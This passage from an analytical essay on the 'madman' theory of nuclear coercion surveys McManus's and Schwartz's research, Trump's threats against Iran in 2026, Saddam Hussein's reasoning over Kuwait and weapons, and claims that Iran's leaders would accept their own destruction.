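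Nixon may have managed to look unstable to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. When they met on 20 October, Nixon complained at length about the lack of Soviet help, and Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Nixon was so emotional about Vietnam that he could not control himself in front of a foreign ambassador. The impression did not change Soviet policy. The threat was also aimed at the wrong government, since a nuclear attack on North Vietnam would have hurt the Soviet Union only if the war had spread, and Moscow could not simply order Hanoi to give way.

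The signal was even harder to interpret because Lin Biao's alert against the Soviet Union fell in the middle of the American one. A Soviet officer who noticed American bombers over the Arctic could reasonably have thought they were related to China.

### Mad about one thing or about everything

McManus thinks the usual question of whether the madman strategy works is too broad. She classifies leaders by how their opponents expect them to behave, whether or not they are really mad. Some seem to calculate rationally from extreme preferences. Others seem to depart from rational calculation, for instance by attacking in a rage. She calls either kind of madness situational if it applies to a single issue or arises only under provocation, and dispositional if it applies all the time. The table gives her prediction and illustrative case for each type.

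| | Extreme preferences | Departures from calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Situational | Helpful: Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Potentially helpful: Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| Dispositional | Harmful: Saddam Hussein before the 2003 invasion | Harmful: Qaddafi in the 1980s |

General madness does harm because of the commitment problem: the victim doubts, as Castro did, that giving in would bring peace. In the earlier example, the victim would have paid 10 to avoid a 2% chance of war, assuming that paying removed the risk entirely. If the blackmailer is so volatile that a 1.5% chance of war would remain, paying prevents an expected loss of only 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so the victim should refuse at a price of 10.

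A more frightening blackmailer does not necessarily win more concessions. A leader who is 30% likely to attack a state that refuses and 29.5% likely to attack one that complies is no better at extracting concessions than the leader with the smaller numbers. The threatened state will also worry that each concession makes the blackmailer stronger, and may prefer to fight now. Andrew Kydd and McManus found a similar effect in an earlier model of bargaining. If a state can attack even after its demand is met, a lower cost of war for that state can make it harder for it to get its way peacefully.

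In September 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had just described him as "half mad", but after meeting him reported "no signs of insanity". British officials thought Hitler acted on calculation, but that his values were abnormal and he would certainly fight if they refused. Hitler also told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain told colleagues he believed Hitler wanted only to unite Germans. He may have exaggerated his trust to win them over, but he evidently thought they would not back concessions without such an assurance.

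Hitler occupied the rest of the Czech lands the following March, and Britain and France gave their guarantee to Poland a few weeks later. His threats were no less believable than they had been at Munich, but the two governments had stopped believing his assurances. They declared war when he attacked Poland.

Khrushchev looked mad in a different way. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had called him "essentially emotional" and capable of acting without thinking of the consequences. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept new terms for West Berlin, which they occupied inside Communist East Germany. The British ambassador in Moscow considered him "a normal human being", but feared that too much firmness over Berlin would provoke a wild reaction. The British government was willing to make concessions, including recognition of East Germany, while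 President Eisenhower thought backing down would do too much damage to the United States. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

Some American officials had come to suspect that Khrushchev's rages were an act. Nixon, then vice president, visited Moscow in July 1959 and concluded that they were. Ten years later he tried a similar act on the Soviets.

According to McManus, Ronald Reagan's administration did not try very hard to influence Qaddafi, whom Reagan called the "mad dog of the Middle East". It thought he was likely to attack at any time, provoked or not. After a bombing at a Berlin discotheque in 1986, American aircraft struck targets in Libya, including the barracks where Qaddafi lived. The White House had prepared a statement calling his death, if it happened, "a fortunate by-product" of self-defence. Reagan said publicly that the raid would give Qaddafi reasons to change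 his behaviour, but McManus thinks the Americans more likely hoped to kill him. He survived, and in the early 2000s he gave up terrorism and his weapons programmes, so he was probably easier to influence than Reagan's officials believed.

Saddam Hussein had a similar problem. George W. Bush's officials believed he would seek more power whatever happened, so readmitting weapons inspectors in late 2002 did not prevent the 2003 invasion.

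The cases fit the theory, but they also differ in other ways. Hitler led a rearmed Germany against a British government that dreaded war, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi ruled much weaker states and faced a superpower. Saddam and Qaddafi might have done as badly if everyone had thought them sane. McManus acknowledges that other factors mattered and says the cases show only that her argument is plausible.

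### Leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*, tested the idea on more leaders, using news reports to measure how often people described each one as mad. To study general deterrence, she asked whether leaders with such reputations were more likely to become targets of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. To study coercion during a crisis, she asked whether the other side was more likely to respond in kind when these leaders started a dispute.

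McManus's 2021 correction to *Crazy Like a Fox?* revises the results because the original miscoded military strength. The deterrence test covers 62,384 observations, each a pair of leaders in a given year, and a dispute began in about 0.7% of them. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were much more likely to be the target. For a pair with average risk, the estimate implies an increase from 0.7% to roughly 6% a year. A slight reputation also raised the risk, but much less.

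This result stays large and statistically significant in all her checks, including when she drops quotations from the news reports, uses only non-American sources, or compares only pairs of countries with a recent history of disputes. But it may depend heavily on a few leaders. Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 observations that influence the estimate most.

Some of the causation may also run in reverse, since newspapers call leaders mad when they are already in trouble with other countries. McManus reduces this problem by measuring reputation a year earlier and controlling for recent disputes, but a long quarrel can keep producing both insults and new clashes.

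McManus's crisis test covers 759 disputes, and the target responded in kind in 42% of them. When the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, the estimate implies a response in about 59% of otherwise average cases. Opponents therefore stood up to these leaders more often, whereas the madman strategy predicts that they would back down. But such leaders started only about 14 of the disputes, and the effect disappears when McManus averages leaders' reputations over five or ten years.

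She did find that a slight reputation for madness made opponents less likely to respond when the leader's country had less than about 40% of the two countries' combined military capabilities. A strong reputation for madness did more harm the more powerful the leader's country was. The commitment problem would explain this. A weak state cannot do much with a concession, so giving in to it carries little risk, whereas a strong state with an unstable leader may use the concession to demand more. If so, an American president is among the leaders worst placed to try the strategy.

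Good Authority's *Perhaps Putin thinks acting crazy is a good strategy* applies McManus's findings to Vladimir Putin, who put Russia's nuclear weapons on alert during the invasion of Ukraine. American officials might become more cautious about helping Ukraine if they thought he was crazy enough to do anything, but the article concludes that madmen usually do not get their way.

### What seeming mad costs at home

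Joshua Schwartz ran five survey experiments for *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023) and found that perceived madness brings limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. He thinks earlier research underestimated these advantages. But he also found that perceived madness significantly hurts leaders in domestic politics, which may cancel out the gains.

Schwartz's experiments and McManus's statistics measure different things. In an experiment, a researcher can vary how mad a leader seems and hold everything else constant, which is impossible with historical leaders. But survey respondents have never had to decide whether to trust a foreign ruler with their country's security, and they may pay less attention than a government would to what happens after a concession. It is quite possible that seeming mad makes a leader's threats more believable in a single confrontation but also makes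 his neighbours want to be rid of him.

Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* draws on surveys of the American public to explain how disapproval at home weakens a leader abroad. Voters value competence, so they dislike a leader who seems crazy. Foreign governments notice his unpopularity and doubt that he can keep up a costly policy, so his threats lose credibility. Nixon seems to have understood the danger, since he hid his 1969 alert from the American public. He said privately in 1973 that the United States would never have a madman as president because the system throws such people out.

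Making the threats in secret does not solve the problem, because an adversary can more easily dismiss a signal that nobody at home can see. A leader who threatens in public suffers politically at home, but he also has more to lose by backing down.

### Trump before the Iran war

Trump makes his threats in public and has talked openly about seeming crazy. In 2017 he reportedly told his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, not to give South Korea thirty days to make concessions on a trade agreement, but to tell the Koreans that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". Gary Cohn, Trump's economic adviser, reportedly prevented a withdrawal by taking the letter announcing it from Trump's desk. In 2019 Trump claimed that his approach to North Korea, which people had called crazy, had brought its leader to the negotiating table.

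Trump's 2025 tariffs tested the strategy on a larger scale, though the threats were economic. The European Union, Vietnam and Israel offered to lower their trade barriers, and Britain made limited concessions. But the markets and the public reacted badly, and Trump paused many of the tariffs for 90 days before reaching any deal. He then cut the rate on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% without getting any specific, substantive concession from Beijing. Responsible Statecraft argues that by backing down he may have shown that he was less crazy than he wanted others to think, and that Nixon had made the same mistake.

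This can happen quickly. Suppose an opponent thinks there is a 10% chance that a leader is mad, that a mad leader would carry out half of his threats, and that a sane one would carry out none. After the leader drops one threat for nothing in return, the opponent's estimate of the chance that he is mad falls to about 5%. After four such threats it is 0.7%, which is below the 1% that Ellsberg's blackmailer needed. A threat withdrawn in return for a real concession does not have this effect.

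### Trump's threats against Iran

In the spring of 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Trump had set Iran a deadline to make a deal on the wider conflict and the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. On 7 April, hours before the deadline, he wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight", according to *Trump's Iran Threat Sparks Fresh Questions About His Fitness for Office* (2026), a post on the small news blog WPS News. He had reportedly also threatened to destroy Iran's bridges and power plants. Pope Leo called the threat to the Iranian people "truly unacceptable", and Republican and Democratic politicians expressed concern.

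Trump did not mention nuclear weapons, but many people understood his words as a threat of mass destruction. The threat differed from the one Ellsberg had in mind because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Carrying it out would have been a crime and a political disaster for Trump, but not suicide. Iran's leaders had to judge whether he would accept those consequences, and they already knew that he was willing to bomb them.

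The April deadline did not settle the dispute. In June Trump again threatened a "harsh attack". On 13 July he said he would impose a 20% toll on ships passing through the strait, but he backed down the next day, as Raw Story's *'Madman' Trump alarms expert after backing down from 'infelicitous' threat* (2026) reported. The toll would have applied to shipping in general, including ships from friendly countries, so it was a strange way to pressure Iran.

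By August the Italian news site Il Post was asking what purpose Trump's threats still served. Its *A cosa servono le minacce di Trump, a questo punto?* (2026) observes that he had been making and withdrawing threats for months, and had got the opposite of what he wanted from Iran. On 11 October the columnist Sabrina Haake (2026), in *Lock him up*, described a seven-month-old conflict with "no end in sight". Haake is a harsh critic of Trump, but the length of the conflict is a matter of fact. The threats had not forced Iran into a lasting settlement, although they may have won smaller concessions.

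*Trump's 'madman theory' backfires* (Henderson, 2026) recounts how some of Trump's supporters applied the madman theory to the war. They believed he was in full control of himself and wanted Iran to think otherwise so that it would back down. This reading is hard to disprove by pointing to apparent failures, because a supporter can always say that Iran would have done worse things if it had been less afraid.

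AlterNet's *Why the 'madman theory' doesn't hold up* reports the opposite view, that Trump is "ludicrously easy to predict". If he usually makes an extreme threat and then drops it, an opponent can wait without deciding whether he is mad. The July toll and the pattern Il Post describes fit this reading well. The war does not, since Trump attacked Iran when it might have expected him to back off.

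*Trump's renewed threats against Iran reek of desperation* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, describes Tehran in June as unmoved by "psychological warfare and manufactured deadlines" and ready for a war of endurance. A government under threat has every reason to say this whether or not it is frightened, so the article is poor evidence of what Iran's leaders believed. It is better evidence of the weakness they hoped to exploit, because its headline refers to Trump's "political clock" running out, which is the domestic cost that Schwartz identified.

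The commitment problem is another possible explanation, and it applies even if Iran's leaders believed everything Trump said on 7 April. They would still have had to ask whether a deal over the strait would protect them from the next attack, since control of the strait was one of their few ways of hurting the United States and its allies. A president who talks about the death of a civilisation makes refusal look more dangerous, but he also makes it harder to believe that a deal would satisfy him.

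These explanations lead to opposite advice. If Iran thought Trump was bluffing, he needed to make fewer threats and carry out the ones he made. If it feared he would attack whatever it did, more convincing threats would have made matters worse, and he needed to offer a promise Iran could rely on, perhaps guaranteed by other governments. The first explanation is more plausible for the summer, when Iran had already seen Trump retreat from several threats. The second is more plausible for April, when Iran was in the middle of a war with two stronger enemies. Only records of what Iran's leaders said to one another could settle the matter. Whether those leaders value their own survival as other leaders do is a separate, older dispute.

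## Saddam Hussein's Iraq and the case against relying on deterrence

American officials had similar doubts about Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq rather than wait to learn whether threats could restrain him once he had nuclear weapons. Saddam recorded many of his private meetings, and the invading troops captured the recordings, so historians can check claims about his reasoning more closely than they can for most dictators.

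### Bush's argument and the reply

In his *Commencement Address at the United States Military Academy in West Point* (2002), President George W. Bush told new army officers that Cold War strategies still applied in some cases but were no longer enough. He said deterrence "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend", and that containment was impossible when "unbalanced dictators" could put chemical, biological or nuclear weapons on missiles or "secretly provide them to terrorist allies". He did not name Iraq, but his administration soon applied the argument to it.

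Bush's two fears about dictators are different. An unbalanced ruler might ignore a threat that would stop anyone else, while even a rational one might give a bomb to terrorists if he thought nobody could trace it, because the chance of retaliation would then be close to zero. Kenneth Pollack, a former National Security Council official who favoured war, called Saddam "unintentionally suicidal", which suggests that Saddam wanted to live but kept misjudging what could kill him.

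Mearsheimer and Walt (2003), in *An Unnecessary War*, replied that the United States could contain Saddam even if he acquired nuclear weapons. They pointed out that he had started two wars in about thirty years at the top of Iraqi politics, against Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. Both times, they argued, Iraq was in trouble and the target looked weak. He had used chemical weapons on Iranians and Kurds, who could not reply in kind, but never on Americans or Israelis.

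They also thought that a nuclear Saddam could not blackmail anyone who had nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, since carrying out the threat would destroy him. Giving a bomb to al-Qaeda would mean losing control of something he had spent twenty years trying to get, and the Americans might attack him if they merely suspected he had done it. In Prospect's reprint, *An unnecessary war* (2003), they quoted Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, who had written three years earlier that Iraqi nuclear weapons would be "unusable" because using them would bring "national obliteration".

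This is a good answer to the charge that Saddam was unbalanced, and a reasonable one to the fear about terrorists. It is weaker against Pollack, because two ruinous wars are what one would expect from a leader who wants to survive but judges risks badly.

### What Saddam expected over Kuwait

On 25 July 1990, a week before the invasion of Kuwait, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam that the United States took no position on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. In their longer paper, *Can Saddam Be Contained?* (2002), Mearsheimer and Walt argue that this was in effect a green light, whatever the Americans intended. They conclude that deterrence did not fail in 1990, because "it was never tried".

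Historians who have used the Iraqi records reject the claim that Glaspie gave Saddam a green light to invade Kuwait. Chardell (2023), in *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered*, found that she had given Iraqi diplomats the same message at least twice in the previous week, so it was not new. Saddam was also not inclined to trust her. He thought that Soviet decline would leave the United States unchecked for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance, and that the Americans and Israelis would use those years to dominate the Persian Gulf. He expected Israel to bomb Iraq, as it had bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad in 1981.

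Kuwait was pumping more oil than its agreed quota, which kept prices low while Iraq was struggling with some $80 billion of debt from the war with Iran. Saddam concluded that the Kuwaiti royal family was part of this supposed plot and was helping to weaken Iraq before the Israeli attack he expected. In June his government drew up one plan to take two islands and a strip of Kuwaiti territory, and another to take the whole country. It leaned towards the smaller plan until late July, when Saddam decided that holding all of Kuwait would do more to deter the United States and Israel.

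Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister in 1990, denied after the war that Glaspie had given a green light. He said Saddam had expected a severe American reaction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Envoy Never Gave Green Light to Hussein, Aziz Says*. General Wafic al-Samarrai, who ran Iraqi military intelligence, said almost the opposite in Frontline's *oral history* of the war: even in the last hours before the invasion, Saddam never thought the allies would strike him.

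Both men had reasons to shape their accounts, since Aziz still served Saddam and Samarrai had become his enemy. But the accounts are closer than they look, because Saddam could expect American hostility without expecting a war that he would lose. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), a summary of talks by three scholars, includes the historian Amatzia Baram's view that Saddam was confident of fighting the Americans to a standstill and thought they would leave early for fear of casualties. Samarrai recalled warning Saddam about the F-117 stealth aircraft and being told that Iraqi shepherds could see it. Saddam also proposed to defeat cruise missiles by throwing mud and water at their radar screens.

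Suppose that seizing Kuwait was worth 10 to Saddam, and that he saw a 50% chance of an American war that he thought would cost him 40. Invading was then worth 10 − 20 = −10 to him. If S, the value of not invading, was 0, he would have stayed at home. If he believed that his enemies' plot would ruin him anyway, so that S was −20, he would have invaded. But had he known that the war would cost him 400, invading would have been worth −190, and he would not have done it even with S at −20. On these figures, he would have invaded only if he exaggerated both his enemies' plans and the strength of his army.

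Mearsheimer and Walt were right that Saddam acted from a sense of weakness, but they excuse him too easily by claiming that nobody tried to deter him. Samarrai thought a clear ultimatum could have stopped him, and it might have, if it had also persuaded him that he would lose. But it might equally have confirmed his belief in a plot.

Saddam told Glaspie on 25 July that if the Americans pushed Iraq too far, "we will cease to care and death will be the choice for us". Taken literally, the remark fits Pollack's description of a suicidal leader. Glaspie heard it as closer to pleading, and Saddam's later conduct suggests she was right. By mid-February 1991, after a month of American bombing, he was looking for a way to leave Kuwait before a ground war began. Mearsheimer and Walt note that he balked only when the Americans insisted his army leave its equipment behind.

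### Missiles without chemical warheads

During the war Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads. They damaged roughly 4,000 buildings. Twenty Israelis died, nearly all from heart attacks or from misusing gas masks worn in case the warheads were chemical. Iraq had plenty of chemical weapons and had used them often in the 1980s.

The usual explanation is a warning from James Baker, the American secretary of state, who met Aziz in Geneva on 9 January 1991. Baker brought a letter for Saddam in which President George H. W. Bush threatened "a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Aziz refused to take the letter and complained that its language was improper, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, January 9, 1991*. He also said that Iraq would "absolutely" attack Israel if anyone attacked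 Iraq.

Baker went further in conversation, telling Aziz that after a chemical or biological attack Americans would "demand vengeance" and the war's aim would become the removal of the regime (Buch and Sagan, 2013, *Why Saddam never used chemical arms*). Many people took "vengeance" to mean nuclear weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, an arms control research group, Bush had privately ruled them out even if Iraq used chemical weapons. Baker later called this policy "calculated ambiguity".

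Several Iraqis have said that the warning worked. Samarrai called it "quite severe, and quite effective". *Saad al Bazzaz: An Insider's View of Iraq*, in Middle East Quarterly, reports the same explanation from Saad al-Bazzaz, another former insider, who said that Aziz had passed the threat on to Saddam. American officials drew a lesson from it. In 1996 the defence secretary, William Perry, recalled the Gulf War when he promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response to any chemical attack, as quoted in Sagan (2000), *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*.

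The captured records cast doubt on this explanation. David Palkki, who worked on them at the US National Defense University, told the Washington Institute that Saddam thought an American nuclear strike was possible whether or not he used chemical weapons. His government rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed its best troops. He had also believed for more than a decade that the Americans wanted to overthrow him. Like Castro in 1962, he may have expected to be punished whatever he did, which would have weakened the threat. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Saddam could have seen some chance of a nuclear strike and still thought that a chemical attack would make one much more likely.

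Other evidence also suggests that deterrence did little to restrain Iraq. Saddam set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields, although Bush's letter had forbidden that too. After his capture, he told interrogators he had not known that Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, tested a range of explanations against the records and concluded that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal part in Iraq's restraint towards Israel. Technical problems do not explain this restraint either. Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam in January 1991 that the chemical and biological weapons were ready. The Scuds were also reaching their targets.

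Buch and Sagan think Saddam was saving his chemical and biological weapons to protect his regime. In a recorded meeting in mid-January, he ordered chemical and biological warheads prepared for use against Riyadh, Jeddah and "all the Israeli cities", but only if there was "a great necessity". He said that if his officers no longer heard his voice, they would hear somebody else's, and could attack on that person's order. After his capture, he said it would have been stupid to use the weapons when Iraq's sovereignty was not under threat.

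Saddam expected Israel to reason the same way. He predicted that it would answer conventional missiles with conventional missiles because it would fear Iraq's chemical ones. Israel did not retaliate at all, for its own reasons and under American pressure, so his prediction was never tested.

This explanation fits the recordings best, and it means Mearsheimer and Walt were half right. They overstated the importance of Baker's warning, but they also said that Saddam would use such weapons only if someone threatened his survival. Holding them back made sense only if he thought using them early would make things worse for him. Whether this counts as deterrence depends on whether the term includes a general fear of American and Israeli power as well as the effect of a particular threat. Palkki thought deterrence had succeeded through a combination of causes.

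The same evidence suggests that marching on Baghdad in 1991 would have been very dangerous. Saddam had told his officers how to launch without him, and he wrongly believed that his chemical arsenal was 200 times as powerful as it had been in the war with Iran. Near the end of the war, Samarrai found him frightened and asking whether the allies would come as far as the capital. When they stopped, Saddam concluded that his weapons had deterred them. Samarrai gave him simpler explanations at the time, including that the allies had achieved their goal of freeing Kuwait.

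### A bomb as cover for a conventional war

Mearsheimer and Walt wrote before historians could read the captured records, and those from the late 1970s weaken their case most. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, found that Saddam wanted a nuclear weapon largely so that he could fight a conventional war against Israel. He hoped to win back the land Israel took in 1967 through a long war of attrition, in which the Arab states' larger populations and economies would give them the advantage.

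The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes Saddam explaining his reasons to Iraqi officers in 1978. He said that once the Arab armies deployed, Israel would threaten them with an atomic bomb, and they would have to stop unless they had a bomb of their own to answer the threat and "make the conventional armies fight without using the atom". He added that an Arab bomb would finish Israel, while an Israeli bomb "will not end the Arabs".

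He returned to the idea on 27 March 1979, a few months before he became president, at a meeting about the Arab League's expulsion of Egypt for making peace with Israel. The Wilson Center's *Revolutionary Command Council Meeting after the Baghdad Conference of 1979* (1979) records Saddam telling his colleagues that Iraq should press the Soviets for "one weapon". Iraq would hold it back unless Israel attacked Iraqi or Syrian civilian sites, and meanwhile would fight a "patient war", taking the land metre by metre.

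The bomb was meant to let Saddam attack Israel with conventional forces by making an Israeli nuclear reply less likely. Suppose he valued the lost territory at 10, expected to lose 5 in a conventional war, and saw a 5% chance that Israel would reply with a nuclear strike in which he would lose 1,000. War would then be worth 10 − 5 − 50 = −45, and he would hold back. If an Iraqi bomb cut that chance to 0.1%, war would be worth 10 − 5 − 1 = 4, and he would attack. He is equally rational and values his own life equally in both cases.

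Saddam assumed that Israel could be deterred and would not risk destruction to keep the Golan Heights, as Waltz had assumed about the Sinai. He gave little thought to the obvious risk that Israel might see an attack on the Golan as the start of an attack on Israel itself and use its nuclear weapons at once. Nor did he explain how Iraq would supply several divisions so far from home.

Mearsheimer and Walt considered the possibility that a nuclear Iraq would invade Kuwait again. They argued that the United States could expel it a second time, because Saddam would rather withdraw than die. They may be right, but an American president would have to fight a nuclear state based on a judgement about its ruler. Their argument also offers little help to Israel, whose nuclear monopoly Saddam wanted to end.

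It is harder to say how far these remarks predict what Saddam would have done in 2003. He made them before eight years of war with Iran and a defeat in Kuwait, and he risked nothing by boasting about Israel to Baathist officials. However, Raad Hamdani, an officer who became one of his trusted subordinates, thought he meant it. The Scud attacks are better evidence because Saddam tried a small version of the plan in 1991, firing conventional missiles at Israeli cities while relying on his chemical weapons to limit the reply.

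### What he could not find out

Ibrahim Al-Marashi, reviewing a later article by Brands and Palkki on Saddam's view of the United States, complained that they portray Saddam as rational on some pages and deluded on others. A leader can be both, because instrumental rationality is compatible with wildly wrong beliefs. Saddam, for example, believed that Jews largely controlled American policy.

His way of staying in power made the errors worse. Kevin Woods, who also spoke at the Washington Institute, said Saddam wanted only raw intelligence from his spies and did the analysis himself. Saddam chose commanders of the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime, because they were relatives, stupid or cowardly. These habits reduced the risk of a coup but left few people willing to correct him. Samarrai says he tried, giving Saddam a seven-page handwritten report on 13 January 1991 that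 predicted Iraq's destruction. By his account, Saddam listened calmly for about three hours but still went to war.

Iraq's enemies had trouble reading Saddam too. After the 1991 war he destroyed his chemical and biological stocks, partly in secret, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that the governments pressuring him never realised how much they had achieved. When an invasion threatened his survival in 2003, he had none of these weapons left to use. McManus counts him among the leaders whose reputation for madness hurt them.

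Bush had grounds for distrusting deterrence, but Saddam's mental state was not one of them. Fear of losing his regime would probably have kept a nuclear-armed Saddam from attacking the United States, but he might well have used the bomb to start a large war in the Middle East, and might have misjudged how his opponents would respond.

In 1994 Saddam moved what remained of his army to the Kuwaiti border, apparently to force a change in the UN weapons inspections. The UN issued a warning and the United States sent more troops to Kuwait. Saddam, who had already fought American forces once and knew what they could do, quickly pulled his army back.

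## Iran and the claim that its leaders would accept destruction

Kenneth Pollack thought that Saddam might destroy himself by accident, but some critics of Iran have argued that its rulers would do so on purpose. Shia clerics have ruled Iran since the 1979 revolution. As far as outsiders know, they have never had a nuclear weapon, and for years the argument over what they would do with one drew mostly on sermons, slogans and schoolbooks. Then Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026, and its leaders had to decide how much destruction to accept.

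### Retaliation as a reward

The historian Bernard Lewis made a strong version of this claim in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2006. He argued that Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and his followers believed the final struggle between good and evil had already begun. Shia Muslims expect that struggle to end with the return of the Hidden Imam, a religious leader who they believe disappeared in the ninth century and is still alive. Lewis assumed that Israel could strike back even after a nuclear attack. But he wrote that for Ahmadinejad and his followers, mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement" (quoted by Israel National News). He reasoned that they would lose little if an enemy destroyed a world they thought was ending anyway, and that they expected believers who died to go to heaven.

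In the attack condition, this makes C negative. Suppose a leadership gains 10 from attacking and welcomes retaliation as a further gain of 1,000. Attacking is worth 10 + 20 = 30 with a 2% chance of retaliation, and 510 with a 50% chance. A more credible threat would make attacking more attractive, so the other side would have to rely on denial or destroy the weapons first.

In a milder version of the claim, Iran's leaders would count their people's deaths as a loss but accept them to destroy Israel. *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009), by the national security analyst Andrew Grotto, discusses a remark by Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, that some Israeli experts thought Iran's leaders might sacrifice half of their people to eradicate Israel. If, for example, the leaders valued Israel's destruction at 600 and the loss of half of Iran at −500, they would attack even if retaliation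 were certain. A certain loss that they valued at −700 would stop them, so deterrence could still work, although the threat would have to be enormous.

Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, used the stronger version. In 2009 he told *The Atlantic* that "you don't want a messianic apocalyptic cult controlling atomic bombs", as CBS News reported. In his September 2012 speech to the UN General Assembly, printed in The Jewish Press (2012), he cited Lewis and said that the Soviets had chosen survival whenever it conflicted with their ideology. He said Iran's leaders might not, arguing that "there were no Soviet suicide bombers". American officials had drawn a similar contrast in 1963, between prudent Soviets and reckless Chinese.

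### Prophecy, volunteers and a sermon

As part of his evidence about prophecy, Lewis pointed to 22 August 2006, the date by which Ahmadinejad had promised to answer an international proposal on Iran's nuclear programme. That year the date coincided with the night on which many Muslims commemorate Muhammad's journey to Jerusalem and heaven. Lewis thought it might seem a fitting day to end Israel "and if necessary" the world, though he said it was far from certain that Ahmadinejad planned any such thing. On the day itself Iran offered to resume negotiations, as *World still here* (2006), a post on the blog Boing Boing, pointed out.

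Lewis's failed date matters less than the reasoning behind it. He acknowledged that Judaism and Christianity also have beliefs about a last battle, so the belief alone cannot explain why Iran would be different. He needed evidence that the people who would control the weapons thought the time for that battle had come and that they should hasten it. Shia tradition condemns people who claim to know the date of the Imam's return.

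The cult of martyrdom is better documented. Lewis quoted a schoolbook in which Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, promised his followers either victory or "the greater freedom which is martyrdom". From about 2003 an Iranian organisation signed up men and women for suicide missions. MEMRI, a group that translates Middle Eastern media, inferred that the government approved, because members of the Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime, attended the registration ceremonies. But a government that asks volunteers to die for it may still care a great deal about its own survival. The recruitment is evidence that Iran's rulers will sacrifice other people's lives, which supports Oren's version of the claim more than Lewis's.

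The most quoted evidence is a remark by Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for ‘red line’* reports that Netanyahu quoted him at the UN as saying that a single nuclear bomb inside Israel "will destroy everything", while the Islamic world would only suffer harm, and that it was "not irrational to contemplate such an eventuality".

Rafsanjani made this remark in a sermon in Tehran in December 2001. He predicted that if the Muslim world had weapons like Israel's, the strategy of the Western powers backing Israel would reach a dead end. Saddam had told his officers much the same in 1978. Both men were comparing how much damage each side could survive, which is ordinary, if chilling, reasoning about deterrence. The remark does not show a wish to die, but it could mean that Rafsanjani thought Muslims could win a nuclear exchange, and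 a leader who believed that would be hard to deter.

Other writers applied Yehezkel Dror's idea of a crazy state to Iran. A. J. Caschetta's *Iran as a ‘Crazy State’*, published by the Middle East Forum, cites the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, the use of human-wave attacks, and Iran's announcement in 2007 that it had detained 14 squirrels for espionage. It also cites Dror's fear of a "crazy martyr state" with a doomsday machine. But Caschetta thought the squirrel story served a purpose, since stories about spies frighten the public and distract people from economic trouble. A regime that invents spies to stay in power cares about its survival, so Iran is a poor example of a state that does not.

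### Khomeini stops a war

Grotto found that the martyr-state view rested on little more than repetition. In a passage reproduced in Scoblete's *How Bad Arguments About Iran Spread* (2013), he wrote that no government in recorded history had knowingly followed policies that would directly cause its own destruction. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before treating Iran as the exception. But Grotto's claim covers only governments that knew their policies would destroy them. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait almost destroyed his regime, but it isn't a counterexample because he expected to get away with it.

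Grotto also stressed that the constitution gave the final word on foreign policy to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, not to Ahmadinejad, the source of most of the apocalyptic quotations. Mehdi Khalaji, an analyst who had studied theology in Qom, likewise contrasted the two men, according to The American Conservative's *Myth of the “Martyr State”*. Another rebuttal in the magazine, *Iran Still Isn’t a Martyr-State*, mocked the idea that a medium-sized regional power was harder to contain than the Soviet Union had been.

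Iran's decision to end its war with Iraq is stronger evidence than any of these arguments. By 1982 Iranian forces had driven the Iraqis out of most of the territory they had taken. Khomeini could have stopped then, but he fought on for six more years, with enormous loss of life, hoping to overthrow Saddam. By the summer of 1988 Iraq was winning again, and the US Navy had fought Iranian forces in the Gulf. That July Khomeini accepted a UN ceasefire, a decision he compared to drinking poison. Earlier that year he had ruled that preserving the Islamic state took priority even over prayer and fasting.

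In 2006 Rafsanjani published the letter in which Khomeini had explained the ceasefire to other officials. Mohsen Rezaei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guard, had told Khomeini that Iran could not expect a victory for five years and would need a long list of weapons, including atomic ones. Rezaei still wanted to keep fighting, which Khomeini dismissed as a slogan. Khomeini, who wrote the schoolbook passage on martyrdom, thus gave up the war when defeat threatened the state he had founded. His long delay also shows that he would tolerate far more death than most rulers before doing so.

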